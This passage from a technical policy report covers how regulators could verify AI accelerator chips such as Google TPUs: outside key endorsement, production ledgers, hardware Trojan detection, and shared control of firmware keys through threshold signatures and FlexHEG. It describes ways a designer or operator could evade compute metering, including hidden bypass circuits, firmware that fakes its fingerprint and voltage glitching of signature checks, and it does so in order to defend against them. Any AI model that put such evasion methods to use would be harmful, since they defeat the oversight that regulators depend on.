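An outside endorser can work alongside the designer. A draft Open Compute Project specification, with contributors from AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom, lets several parties each certify the same device. A data-centre operator might certify its devices so that it can check equipment from many suppliers against one root key. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra already has separate certificate slots for the vendor, the owner and a tenant, each with its own rules about who may fill it. A regulator's certificate could go in a similar slot.

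The second certificate depends on the first when it is signed, because the operator normally relies on the vendor's endorsement to know that the device is genuine. The Open Compute Project describes this as trust at a point in time. If a thief later stole the vendor's signing key, certificates that the operator had already issued would remain trustworthy. The dependence is more serious for a regulator who distrusts the vendor from the start, and only separate evidence, such as a witnessed reading at the factory, would remove it.

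OpenTitan goes further and lets the chip change owners. It distinguishes the Silicon Creator, which has the chip made, from the Silicon Owner, which decides what software it runs. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* sets out the procedure:

1. The current owner erases its secrets and sends the chip a signed command to unlock. Until the transfer is complete, the chip's attestations name no owner.
2. The new owner generates three key pairs, one for approving software, one for unlocking the chip and one for endorsing the next owner. It sends the public keys to the current owner.
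3. The current owner signs those public keys. The Silicon Creator can do so instead, but it cannot unlock a chip that an owner has locked.
4. The chip checks the signature when it restarts, stores the new public keys and generates a new random secret, from which it derives a new owner identity.
5. Once the new owner's software has started successfully, the chip disables the old owner's keys.

A newer OpenTitan draft aims for ownership transfer "without assistance (or interference) from the manufacturer". A regulator that became the owner of a TPU with this feature would have an identity key that the chip itself generated after leaving the factory, rather than one Google created.

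That key would still depend on Google. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* explains that the Silicon Creator can update the start-up code that runs before the owner's software, and this code carries out the transfer and generates the owner's secret. A designer can also order chips with a single permanent owner and the transfer feature disabled. Ownership includes the right to approve software, so a regulator that wanted only a trustworthy identity would also take on control of firmware after manufacture, which is a separate problem.

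### Who could endorse the keys

| Candidate | What it can see for itself | Weakness as an endorser |
|---|---|---|
| Designer (Google) | Everything | It is the party under inspection |
| Foundry | The wafers it prints and the design files it prints them from | It may never handle the finished part, and the designer is a large customer |
| Packaging company | Each finished part, and the key that the part releases | It usually runs the designer's test program on the designer's behalf |
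| Design partner, such as Broadcom | Much of the physical design and the production orders | It may depend heavily on the designer's business |
| Third party at the plant | Whatever the contract or the law lets it observe | It needs access, equipment and staff, and owns none of the records |

Broadcom has helped Google turn its TPU designs into chips that a foundry can make. It knows more about the hardware than any other outsider. But it helped create the product it would be vouching for, and it would lose orders in a dispute with Google.

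A foundry has the advantage of serving many customers, and it already has commercial reasons to count accurately because it bills for the wafers. The packaging company is better placed to link a key to a finished part. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, fabricates many leading AI chips and does much of their packaging, so one company could do both the counting and the linking. That would simplify the count but remove a safeguard. OpenTitan's protection against false keys assumes that the foundry and the packaging company do not collude.

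The most convincing arrangement would probably divide the work between the foundry, which would report how many dies it had made, and a third party, which would read each chip's public key at the final test and sign its certificate. Neither would need to hold a private device key. Google could add its own endorsement to protect itself against mistakes or dishonesty by the others.

### The production ledger as a count of chips

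An outside endorser's list of certified parts would also serve as the register of chips that metering needs. The hypothetical company in the earlier example ran 20,000 chips and left 8,000 off its register. If a third party had certified all 20,000 at the factory, the regulator would receive reports from only 12,000 and could ask where the others were.

Certificates alone would not give a complete count, because a chip can compute without one. The ledger has to track parts from the wafer onwards. Suppose the foundry prints 500 wafers with room for 60 large dies each, or 30,000 in total, and 20,000 survive testing and packaging. To hide 8,000 working chips, somebody would have to record 18,000 failures instead of 10,000. The resulting yield of 40% might be believable for a new and very large chip, so the regulator would want to see the rejects or watch their destruction. Each accelerator also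 needs a fixed number of memory stacks, usually from other companies, so the memory orders give a rough second count.

OpenTitan's identification number is a convenient way to connect these records. The tester writes it during wafer test to track the silicon through manufacturing, and according to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, the chip also mixes it into its cryptographic identity. The certificate at the end of the line can therefore refer to the same die that appeared in the foundry's records at the start. At the end of the process, the factory server sends the certificates to a device registry, and the Silicon Creator can publish a list of those it has revoked. An outside endorser would want to run the registry itself or put each batch in a transparency log that Google could not edit.

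A well-kept ledger would therefore support the claims that a given key belongs to a part from a given production run and that the run contained a given number of working parts. This would stop Google from having an ordinary server endorsed as a TPU, and would expose the 8,000 missing chips. It would not expose the company's two other methods of under-reporting, which used false or missing counting firmware on genuine chips. The endorser also would not know whether the circuits match the published design, because watching a part produce a key doesn't reveal what else the part can do.

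The ledger also covers only production the endorser knows about. A company could order a second run from another foundry, or have a variant made without the identity block. Few foundries can make a competitive accelerator today, so a regulator that had agreements with all of them would be hard to avoid.

### Real cases of outside provisioning

Intel offers the closest documented service. In the process that Chowdhury and colleagues describe, a test house reads the public key from each die and puts it in a signed file with the die's unique identifier. A separate certificate facility uses the file to prepare a request for each key, which a certificate authority signs. The test house writes the certificates into the parts and then permanently disables access to the memory that holds them. No manufacturing secrets pass through the certificate facility. Intel can also generate key pairs elsewhere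 and supply them to be injected into the chips, which costs less but means that the private keys exist outside the chips.

This separates the endorser from the plant, and potentially from the designer. But the facility relies on the file and never sees the chip, so a false entry in the file would receive a genuine certificate. The customer can also supply its own certificate authority, which makes the customer the endorser again. Chowdhury and colleagues name no customers and give no volumes.

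In its 2024 account of Private Cloud Compute, which runs on Apple's own chips, Apple states that several of its teams check new servers against independent records when they reach the data centre, while an observer unaffiliated with Apple monitors the process. Each server then receives a certificate for keys rooted in its chip. The observer is involved only after the chip has left the factory, and Apple still runs the process. Even so, the arrangement shows that a company can admit an outsider to this step without stopping production. Neither example involves a regulator or gives the outsider authority to refuse a certificate against the designer's wishes.

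### Foreign plants, leaks, old chips and repairs

Much of the manufacturing takes place in Taiwan. An American or European regulator cannot order a Taiwanese plant to admit an inspector, but a government could require Google to write the inspector's access into its manufacturing contracts. The arrangement would last only as long as Taiwan's authorities and the plant's owner accepted it. A treaty that included China would be harder, because Taiwan would probably not welcome Chinese inspectors and China might not accept a count that Taiwan certified. Making wafers at TSMC's Arizona plant would put that stage under American law, but testing and packaging would have to happen there too, because the chip usually gets its key at those stages.

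If the endorser held injected keys, a thief who stole them could impersonate the chips. If it held only public keys, the danger would be theft of its signing key, which would let the thief certify devices that don't exist. A log of each batch's size when it left the plant would make such additions visible. The list of parts is also commercially sensitive, since it would reveal how many TPUs Google buys and when. A third party on the test floor might see rivals' products as well, so other customers of the plant would want a say in its rules.

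Chips already in service are the largest gap. Recording their existing keys on site would not rule out copies made at the factory, so a regulator could also require a separate security module on each board. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that such a module would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. The regulator would first have to find the chips through self-reports, intelligence and whistleblowers, which is less reliable than intercepting new chips at the factory. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds that a retrofitted module may be easier to detach.

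*Technical Options* estimates that adding security hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the older generation would stay useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If a TPU already contains a suitable root of trust, outside endorsement could start sooner, because it would change the factory's procedure and not the circuits.

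The ledger would need regular updates as failed chips were replaced. If 5% of the 20,000 chips failed each year, the company would install 1,000 replacements a year, and a dishonest company could report working chips as dead. The regulator would need to cancel the old identity and see the old part returned or destroyed. Caliptra has a state for returned parts that reopens debugging access and ends the chip's working life, and another state that erases the chip's secrets. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction, which would cost less than following all of them.

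None of these sources gives a price for outside endorsement. The main expense would probably be trained staff at every test site, since the equipment resembles what careful manufacturers already use. Replacing deployed chips would cost far more. Baker and colleagues calculate $120 billion for 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, so regulators would probably accept weaker evidence for older chips until they wear out. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing is becoming less concentrated, so the longer this takes, the more foundries and countries a ledger would have to cover.

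## Could outsiders find a bypass that the designer built in on purpose?

An endorser on the factory floor could confirm that a TPU produced a certain key, but the key would reveal nothing about the rest of the chip. Google could have designed the circuits so that some operations never reach the usage counter. A hidden function deliberately placed in a chip's circuits is called a hardware Trojan. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical form, in which a trigger waits for a rare condition and a payload then changes the chip's behaviour. Factory tests are unlikely to produce that condition, so the chip passes them.

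Most research on hardware Trojans is about ones that a foundry might add to a company's design. The company trusts its own design, so it can look for differences between the design and the chip. A regulator inspecting a TPU has no design it can trust, because Google made the design. If Google included a bypass, an honest foundry would manufacture it, and comparing the chip with the design would not reveal it.

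The closest common comparison for a regulator looking for a deliberate bypass is a company that buys part of a chip design from a supplier. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Design for Assurance*, note that such parts may contain undocumented functions and that the buyer has no trusted reference to compare them with. The regulator would have the same problem, but it would be examining a whole accelerator, and Google would not be trying to win its business.

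The regulator therefore has to establish both that the chips in the data centre match the design Google disclosed and that the disclosed design has no hidden function. These two tasks need different tools.

### Comparing a chip with its drawing

Engineers describe a chip in several forms. They write code, called register-transfer level (RTL) code, that specifies how data moves between the chip's small memory cells at each clock tick. Software translates the code into a netlist, which lists every component and connection, and then into a layout, the geometric drawing that the foundry prints. An inspector works backwards from the chip:

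1. The inspector removes the chip's layers one at a time by polishing or etching.
2. A scanning electron microscope photographs each exposed layer. In CASA's *how idea stealers tick*, an article from a German research cluster on computer security, a picture of a chip's bottom layer combines 2,000 separate images.
3. Software lines up the pictures with the disclosed layout and flags any differences.
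4. Other software works out the components and connections from the pictures. This is circuit extraction, and the inspector can compare the resulting netlist with the one Google disclosed.

Baker and colleagues note that the chip industry already uses these methods to investigate faulty chips and to gather evidence for intellectual property lawsuits. An inspector could instead rerun the software that turns the code into a layout. But the software may give a different result each time, and running it on a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

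The best published detection experiment is from 2023. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that a team there and at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy examined chips from four manufacturing generations, at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. The team could not add Trojans to finished chips, so the chips' designer altered the drawings instead, creating 40 small mismatches between the drawings and the chips. The rest of the team then searched for them without knowing where they were or what they looked like. They found 37 and missed three subtle ones, all at 28 nanometres.

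The comparison also flagged 500 unaltered cells (the small standard circuits that perform logical operations) out of more than 1.5 million, or about one in 3,000. At that rate, checking an accelerator with a billion cells would produce about 330,000 false alarms, and somebody would have to rule out each one.

On a 28-nanometre chip, a single speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells, and current accelerators have much finer features. The Bochum researchers expect clean rooms, specialised microscopes and machine learning to improve the results. Their images covered only the lowest layers, where the cells are, so a full inspection would also have to check the wiring above. Most importantly, the team had a drawing it could trust.

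Imaging is also expensive. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), good images of the layer that connects the transistors to the wiring cost 16 times as much as images of a wiring layer, so inspectors can examine only a small number of chips. X-ray microscopes can image some layers instead, but Fraunhofer IKTS's *Nanoanalytics for Microchips* gives their resolution as 30 to 40 nanometres, which is enough only for the larger wiring. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) notes that ordinary electron-microscope images don't capture every relevant difference, and that more sensitive imaging of a whole chip would be costly and difficult.

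Baker and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could save time by stripping many copies of a chip, each down to a different layer, and photographing them all at once. This would destroy more chips, because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers and each layer would need its own copy.

### How many chips to open

Because inspection destroys the chip, a regulator can only take samples. If a share p of the chips contains an alteration and the regulator opens n of them at random, the chance of opening at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 1% altered and 300 samples, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The number of samples needed depends heavily on the share altered:

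| Share of chips altered | Random samples for a 95% chance of opening at least one | Cost at $30,000 a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 | $180,000 |
| 5% | 59 | $1.8 million |
| 1% | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $90 million |

The figures assume a very large fleet. In a fleet of 20,000 chips, about 2,800 samples would be enough to catch an alteration in 0.1% of them. The costs cover only the destroyed chips, not the laboratory work.

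Under-reporting on a large scale requires many altered chips. The hypothetical company in the earlier example ran 20,000 chips and hid two-fifths of its operations. If the altered chips' meters counted nothing, the company would need at least 8,000 of them, and a random sample of six chips would probably include one. If each altered chip hid only part of its work, the company would need more.

The inspector might open an altered chip and still miss the alteration. With 1% of chips altered and 300 samples, the Bochum team's hit rate of 37 in 40 would lower the chance of detecting an alteration from 95% to about 94%. A hit rate of one in two would lower it to about 78%. The inspector should also choose chips at random from the racks, not from a box that the company provides, and keep them under seal until they reach the laboratory.

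Opening more chips does not help find a flaw in the masks, because the foundry uses the same masks to print every chip of a design. The first chip the inspector opens already contains the flaw, and opening 299 more adds only clearer pictures. The flaw is hard to recognise because Google's drawing would show the same circuit. A designer's bypass is also more likely to take this form, because altering only some of the chips would require a second set of masks, which is expensive, and the foundry would know about it.

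### Searching the drawing for a hidden function

To find a bypass in the masks, the regulator has to examine the design itself. Engineers usually do this by simulating the design in software on chosen inputs and checking the results. The simulation would miss a bypass if none of those inputs triggered it.

Formal verification can cover every possible input. The engineer states a property, for example that the counter always rises by the number of operations performed, and software tries to prove it mathematically. Fan, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-IC3*, explain the form of such a proof. A state is the content of all the chip's memory cells at one moment. The software looks for an invariant, a statement about states that meets three conditions:

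- Every starting state satisfies the invariant (Init ⇒ Inv).
- If a state satisfies it, so does every state that can come next (Inv ∧ T ⇒ Inv′, where T stands for the steps the design allows).
- Every state that satisfies it also has the desired property (Inv ⇒ P).

The property then holds at every moment, however long the chip runs and whatever inputs it receives, so a trigger that takes years to complete offers no escape. But the proof covers only the property that the engineer wrote down. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, distinguishes what different checks can establish. For a usage meter, these distinctions would mean the following:

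| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The meter counted correctly in the runs that engineers tried | Every other run |
| Bounded proof | The meter cannot miscount within a set number of clock ticks | Anything later |
| Unbounded proof | The modelled meter never miscounts, under the stated assumptions | Whether the property and the assumptions are the right ones |
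| Equivalence check | Two descriptions, such as the code and the netlist, behave alike | Whether that behaviour is honest |
| Test on a real chip | That chip counted correctly in that test | Other chips and other work |

An inspector cannot write a property to rule out a function that nobody has imagined. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes a way around this problem for some circuits. The software gives two copies of the design the same inputs but lets each start in any state, so one copy may have already received the trigger while the other has not. If the copies can behave differently, something from the past is affecting the result, and the software shows where.

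The researchers tested the method on 28 infected designs for encryption and digital-signature hardware from Trust-Hub, a public collection of Trojans. The method detected all 28, and each proof took one to three seconds on a desktop computer. It needed no trusted drawing and no description of what the circuit was for.

However, the method works well only on circuits whose answer to one input does not depend on earlier inputs, and a usage meter has to remember past work. Duque Antón and colleagues let the engineer declare that certain stored values are legitimate and should be equal in both copies. An inspector might declare the meter's running total legitimate and then look for any other influence from the past. But a full accelerator legitimately stores many values, and the inspector would have to judge each case. The researchers left processors to future work.

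Other tools look for suspicious patterns. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) shows that Trojans written into a chip's code leave recognisable structures in the netlist, and that software can find them without a trusted chip for comparison. This could help a regulator who had to reconstruct the netlist from photographs of a TPU, if the reconstruction was accurate.

Xiao and colleagues trained a classifier on a language model's representation of RTL code. It scored 0.99 out of 1 at detecting Trojans, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. But the clean designs were small, a language model wrote the Trojans, and about 80% of the designs contained one. In a real chip, almost every module would be clean. If a chip had 10,000 modules, one of them infected, and the classifier flagged 1% of the clean ones, an inspector would face about 100 false alarms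 for one Trojan. A determined designer's bypass might also look quite different from the Trojans in the training set.

An inspector who found a miscount would still have to decide whether it was deliberate. Wang cites an industry-sponsored survey from 2024 in which only 14% of chip projects reported success with their first manufactured version. Honest mistakes are therefore common, and a company could plausibly describe a bypass as one. The regulator could require a correction whether or not the miscount was deliberate.

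### What AI tools have added

Formal verification takes a lot of expert labour, and Baker and colleagues doubted that it could easily handle complex hardware. They expected progress in AI to reduce this labour, and several projects in 2026 support that expectation for small designs.

Fan and colleagues connected a language-model agent to a proof program. The agent reads the chip's code and suggests facts that might help complete a proof, and the program checks each suggestion before using it. In one example, two copies of a small controller had to finish at the same time even though one of their inputs could differ. A conventional program produced a fact that held only for the first step. The agent inferred from the code that the two copies always move through the same stages together, which contributes to a full proof.

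The agent's system solved ten of 14 difficult benchmarks, with a limit of one hour each, including four that all three conventional programs tested had failed to solve. Because the proof program checks every step, a mistaken suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a false proof. A regulator could therefore use such an agent without trusting it.

Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, used AI tools to examine the module through which configuration commands enter an open-source Nvidia accelerator. The tools listed what needed protection, described possible attacks and wrote the tests. The module forwarded 30 of 31 test commands without checking whether the sender had permission, and the other went to an unused address. The researchers don't claim that every chip with this module is vulnerable, because the surrounding circuits may do the checking.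 The work shows that AI tools can examine one module of a published design, but the missing check was visible in that design and nobody had tried to hide it.

Two other projects could reduce the work involved. *CircuitProver* (2026) uses AI agents to write proofs about circuits in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step, and keeps the successful proofs in a library. Reusing them could help a regulator that has to examine each new generation of a chip. In *Agentic AI-based Coverage Closure for Formal Verification*, Pothireddypalli, Raman and colleagues (2026) use AI to find parts of a design that no property covers and to write properties for them. They report measurable gains on open-source and internal designs. A hidden function would probably be in a part that the official properties don't cover, so an inspector could use a list of uncovered parts to decide where to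 look.

Adding more AI checkers may not add much assurance because, as Wang notes, they may share training data, assumptions or a mistaken specification, and so all miss the same thing. Wang recommends protecting the acceptance criteria from the party that proposes a design, and using different methods with independently written requirements. For an in-house chip, the regulator would have to write the properties to be checked itself. It should also avoid relying only on AI models from the company under inspection, which could be awkward with Google if its models were among the best available.

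### Firmware that hides its own changes

Clean circuits can still run firmware that contains a bypass, and that firmware may report the fingerprint of a version without one as its own. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a similar problem in 1984 for compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. A corrupted compiler can produce corrupted programs from clean-looking source code, so reading the source code is not enough.

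To avoid this circularity, an inspector has to start with something that cannot change, such as the permanent start-up code. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the scan of sample chips to this code. If it contains no hidden bypass and the circuits around it work as disclosed, the later fingerprints become believable. However, if the scan finds a flaw in the permanent code, nobody can fix it with an electronic update.

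The regulator would also need evidence that the approved firmware stayed on the chip between checks. Baker and colleagues suggest a firmware update that makes secure boot impossible to turn off, although some manufacturers' earlier attempts had exploitable flaws. Another option is to send challenges at random times and demand quick replies, but this may not work in a data centre that is disconnected from outside networks. Both methods still rely on the chip's permanent code and circuits working as the designer claims.

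### Inspecting only a small security block

Inspecting only the root of trust would be much cheaper. A Caliptra block, for example, takes up about one part in 3,200 of a large accelerator's area, so an inspector would have far less to photograph. The regulator could also study Caliptra's published code and prove properties about it before any chip was made, which would give it a trusted drawing to compare with the photographs.

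Baker and colleagues report that the security experts they interviewed often favoured a separate region of the chip used only for security, because it is simpler to protect. Leading AI chips at the time lacked one. Nvidia's GPUs, for example, used a processor that also did other work.

A vetted block might be a decoy. Baker and colleagues warn that a verifier would have to confirm that the root of trust is functionally part of the chip. A TPU could contain a perfect copy of Caliptra that signs reports correctly but does not control which firmware the rest of the chip runs. The verifier would therefore have to trace the connections from the block to the start-up circuits and the firmware memory, and check that no other route exists. This is more work than photographing the block, but much less than examining the whole accelerator.

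How much the approach helps depends on the governance feature. Location verification needs a protected key and a circuit that signs challenges, so an honest, properly connected block would provide most of what it requires. Metering also needs an accurate count, which comes from circuits spread across the accelerator. The security block can correctly sign a total that leaves out some of the arithmetic units, because it has no way to detect the omission. The inspector would therefore have to trace the counting signals back to every unit that can do useful work.

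With FlexHEG, all data entering and leaving the accelerator should pass through a separate processor, so the inspector could focus on checking whether the accelerator has any other connection to the outside. That is simpler than checking whether every unit counts correctly, though the processor would also need inspection.

### The secrets that inspection requires

Each check requires Google to reveal something. Comparing a chip with its drawing requires the layout, and usually the netlist. Searching the drawing for hidden functions works best with the RTL code, which is the most readable description of a TPU and so the most useful to a competitor. Even without these files, opening the chips reveals much of the design, because rivals use circuit extraction to study each other's products. TPUs are harder for rivals to obtain than ordinary GPUs, which are on open sale, so an inspection could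 reveal more to them.

Baker and colleagues think that the disclosure may do less harm than it appears to, since thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading companies' chip technology. A company would also gain some confidence in its own product's security. They suggest that software could compare designs without showing them to the inspector, but this would need computers that the regulator had good reason to trust. More simply, inspectors could work at a Google site with equipment that both sides had examined, and leave with only their conclusions. Google would have to trust the inspectors' discretion, and the public would have to accept their findings without seeing the evidence.

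Alternatively, a designer that the regulator trusts could create the security block, and Google could build it into the TPU. That block would contain no Google secrets, and neither would an open-source one. Google would still have to disclose the circuits that connect the block to the rest of the chip and, for metering, the counting circuits. The regulator could not skip inspecting those circuits to protect Google's secrets, because that is where a decoy or a false count would be.

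## Who could share control of the firmware and licence keys?

If an inspector found no bypass in a TPU's circuits or firmware, that finding would apply only to that chip on that day. Google could sign different firmware the next day and load it on every TPU it operates. For the finding to stay true, someone outside Google would need a say over the firmware signing key. If the chips also needed licences to run, whoever held the licence key could stop them by not signing licences.

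Designers have a practical reason to sign their own updates, since they know their code best and can usually repair it fastest. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies, about one a week. An arrangement that stops Google from loading a false counter could also delay a repair that protects the keys from theft.

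### Revoking the designer's authority

Baker and colleagues single out the designer's usual authority to sign updates as a problem when the verifier does not trust the designer, and conclude that the verifier would need a secure way to revoke the key. Revocation is a normal function of cryptographic systems, which use it to stop a stolen key from becoming a permanent weakness. They do not set out a procedure, but on a chip it would probably work like this:

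1. The regulator examines a new firmware version that contains the public keys of the new key holders and accepts only updates that they have signed.
2. Google signs this version with its old key, because the chips accept no other, and loads it.
3. Each chip raises its minimum version number, which it stores in memory that nobody can turn back. Otherwise Google could reload an older version that still obeys the old key.
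4. Each chip burns a fuse that marks the old key as invalid.
5. The regulator sends each chip a challenge and checks that its attestation reports the new version and the burnt fuse.

The procedure depends on circuits and permanent start-up code that Google designed. If that code checks signatures against a public key built into the chip, and the chip has no fuse for cancelling that key, a firmware update cannot remove Google's ability to sign firmware. The regulator would have to read the permanent code to find out whether this is so. It would also need a securely stored spare key, because if the new holders lost their key after the fuse had cancelled Google's, nobody could update the chips again.

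### From the designer alone to several holders

The table assumes that the same party holds both keys and that the chips stop when their licences run out.

| Who holds the keys | Who can update the firmware | Who can stop the chips | Who can block an urgent fix | How a key is revoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The designer alone | Google | Google | Nobody outside Google | Google moves the chips to another of its own keys |
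| The designer, with outside witnesses | Google, in the witnesses' view | Google | Nobody, if the witnesses only watch | Google does it, and the witnesses record it |
| An escrow agent | Google writes the update and the agent signs it | The agent, on the terms of its contract | The agent, or a court or attacker that stops it from signing | A successor named in the contract takes over with a spare key |
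| A regulator | Google writes the update and the regulator signs it | The regulator | The regulator, by refusing or by being slow | The regulator, or a body that the law names, switches to a spare key |
| Five parties, three of whom must sign | Any three | Any three, by refusing | Any three, by refusing | Three holders approve a new key or a new set of holders |

Adding witnesses would change the present arrangement least. Google would keep its signing key in a hardware security module, and an outsider would watch each use of the key and record the fingerprint of the firmware. Google would lose no time on urgent fixes. The witness would have to be present when the module generated the key, since Google could have copied an older one, and would also have to know that the chips accept no other key. A witness who saw a suspicious fingerprint could report it but could not stop the update.

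Baker and colleagues describe a version of this for licences. The prover sets aside a small number of its own chips, known to the verifier, as the only ones that can approve licence requests. The verifier monitors everything that passes in and out of them, with a network tap or by controlling physical access. The prover grants its own licences, and the verifier learns of every grant but cannot refuse any. In the earlier example, the company could not have kept 8,000 unregistered chips running without the verifier seeing licences sent to them. The prover's main worry would be sabotage of the approving chips, which would leave the whole fleet without licences, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping backups in highly secure places.

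This protects Google from a foreign or hostile regulator better than any other arrangement that gives outsiders useful information. But it works only if the other chips stop without a licence. If a designer built 8,000 chips without the licence check, those chips would send no requests for the verifier to see.

An escrow agent is an independent company that holds something for two parties and releases it on agreed terms. Software customers already use such agents to keep a supplier's source code in case the supplier goes bankrupt. Here the agent would hold the signing key and sign an update once Google had met conditions in the contract, for example that the regulator had reviewed the version. An emergency clause could let the agent sign first and obtain the review afterwards. The terms make the agent predictable, but Google would probably pay its fees, and one burglary or court order could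 reach the key. (The American government's Clipper chip of the 1990s also used escrow, but so that police could decrypt telephone calls.)

A regulator that held the key would not depend on Google's money. It would need staff who can read accelerator firmware, and the Congressional Budget Office expected only ten extra people for everything in the Chip Security Act. If the regulator's signature alone were enough to approve firmware, it could load its own software onto Google's chips, including software that copied models off them. Google would therefore want the chips to require both signatures. Neither side could then change the firmware alone, but Google could delay a correction that the regulator wanted, such as a repair to a counter that missed some operations, so the regulator would need a legal power to order Google to sign.

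### How a threshold signature works

A threshold signature spreads one private key among several holders, so that a set number of them must cooperate to sign. The method works because three points determine a parabola and two do not.

The formula f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x² can hide a private key of 7, which is its value at x = 0. Five holders receive the values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7, and any other three can do so with different multipliers. Two holders cannot, because for every possible key there is a parabola through their two points. Real schemes use the same idea with numbers about 77 digits long and arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime number.

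In practice the holders never reassemble the key, because anyone who saw it could then sign alone. Each holder uses its share to calculate a partial signature on the firmware's fingerprint. In the simplest schemes, a computer then combines three partial signatures, using the same multipliers that would rebuild the key from three shares, into one ordinary signature that the chip checks against one public key.

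If Google generated the key and handed out the shares, it could keep the whole key, and the five holders would provide no protection against Google. The holders can avoid this by running a joint procedure that produces the shares without the whole key ever existing in one place.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a simpler way to achieve the same result, in which holders sign separately and the chip counts the signatures. The chip calculates the fingerprint of the proposed firmware and checks the signatures, ignoring any from a signer who is not on its list or whom it has already counted. It accepts the firmware when it reaches the required number. Unlike a single combined signature, the separate signatures leave a record of who approved each update. However, replacing a holder means changing the list on every chip, whereas the holders of a threshold key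 can issue new shares among themselves. With either method, it is hard to prove that a holder did not sign something. *Technical Options* notes that this would probably take hardware evidence from every device that contains the holder's key.

### A worked example with five holders

Assume five holders, three of whom must sign. Each has a 5% chance of being corrupt, meaning that it would sign false firmware, and what happens to one holder has no bearing on the others. The chance that at least three are corrupt is the sum of the chances for exactly three, exactly four and all five:

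10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116, or about 0.12%

Assume also that each holder has a 10% chance of being unavailable when an urgent fix needs signatures. At least three must be missing to block it:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or about 0.9%

A single holder with the same weaknesses would be corrupt 5% of the time and unavailable 10% of the time, so three out of five is better on both counts. Changing the threshold improves one figure and worsens the other:

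| Signatures needed | Chance that corrupt holders can sign by themselves | Chance that a fix is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

The 0.9% chance of blockage applies to a single fix. If the same odds applied independently to each of 55 fixes in a year, there would be about a 38% chance that at least one was blocked. Corrupt holders can also refuse to sign an honest fix. If 5% of holders refuse for that reason and another 10% are unavailable, the chance that a fix is blocked rises from 0.9% to 2.7%.

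### When the holders are not independent

These probabilities are small only if the holders fail independently. Suppose three of the five are companies in one country and would all obey an order from its government. If there is a 5% chance of such an order, there is a 5% chance that corrupt holders control the key. The arrangement is then no safer than a single holder, because the two foreign holders cannot stop the other three.

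Weaker links between key holders also raise the risk. If each of the five holders still has a 5% chance of being corrupted, but there is a 2% chance that a single event corrupts them all, the chance of a corrupt majority is about 2%. That is some 17 times as high as it would be if the holders were corrupted independently. One such event would be a flaw in a security module that they all bought from the same supplier.

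With an in-house chip, Google might ask to be one of the five keyholders. A regulator checking Google has to assume that Google will use its share against the regulator, so two corrupt holders among the other four would be enough. The chance of that is 1.4%, about 12 times the original figure.

Leaving Google out does not make the other five independent either. Google would still write the firmware, and few people outside the company could judge it. If all five holders relied on the same experts, they could all honestly sign a hidden change that those experts had missed. The holders would need separate reviewers, which would be slow and expensive for a weekly fix. A regulator choosing holders should therefore ask who pays them, whose laws they obey, who made their equipment and who reads the code for them. Adding two more holders with the same answers would hardly help.

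### Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees

The FlexHEG proposal has the most detailed rules for shared control. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a substitute for the trusted third party that rival states lack. A group of authorised parties would sign the firmware of the guarantee processor, the separate chip that monitors the accelerator.

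Under this arrangement, Google could keep signing the TPU's own firmware and fix it without asking anyone, while outsiders would control only the firmware of the guarantee processor, which another company could make. *Technical Options* describes the network card, which handles traffic between servers, as the most promising place for outsiders to build such a processor, because data centres can already swap the card for another manufacturer's. It also suggests fitting processors from three manufacturers that vote on each decision, so that the other two would outvote one with a hidden function.

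The division is incomplete. A processor in the network card can monitor only the traffic that passes through it, so it would miss data that TPUs exchange over direct links between chips. It also needs a count of the operations the accelerator performed. One suggested source is the accelerator's own performance counters, but the count would then depend on Google's firmware again. The processor could instead examine the instructions that the accelerator receives or estimate the work from the accelerator's power use.

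Both chips sit in a sealed enclosure because the operator has them in its building. *Technical Options* describes a common attack in which somebody replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's voltage while it checks the signature, so that the check passes by mistake. An operator who can do this can run altered firmware without anybody's key. Petrie and colleagues would surround the electronics with a fine conducting mesh and measure its electrical properties, which change if a tool breaks through. A battery would keep the sensors working when the power is off. If the sensors detected an intrusion, the device would erase its private keys and could also burn fuses that permanently disable the accelerator.

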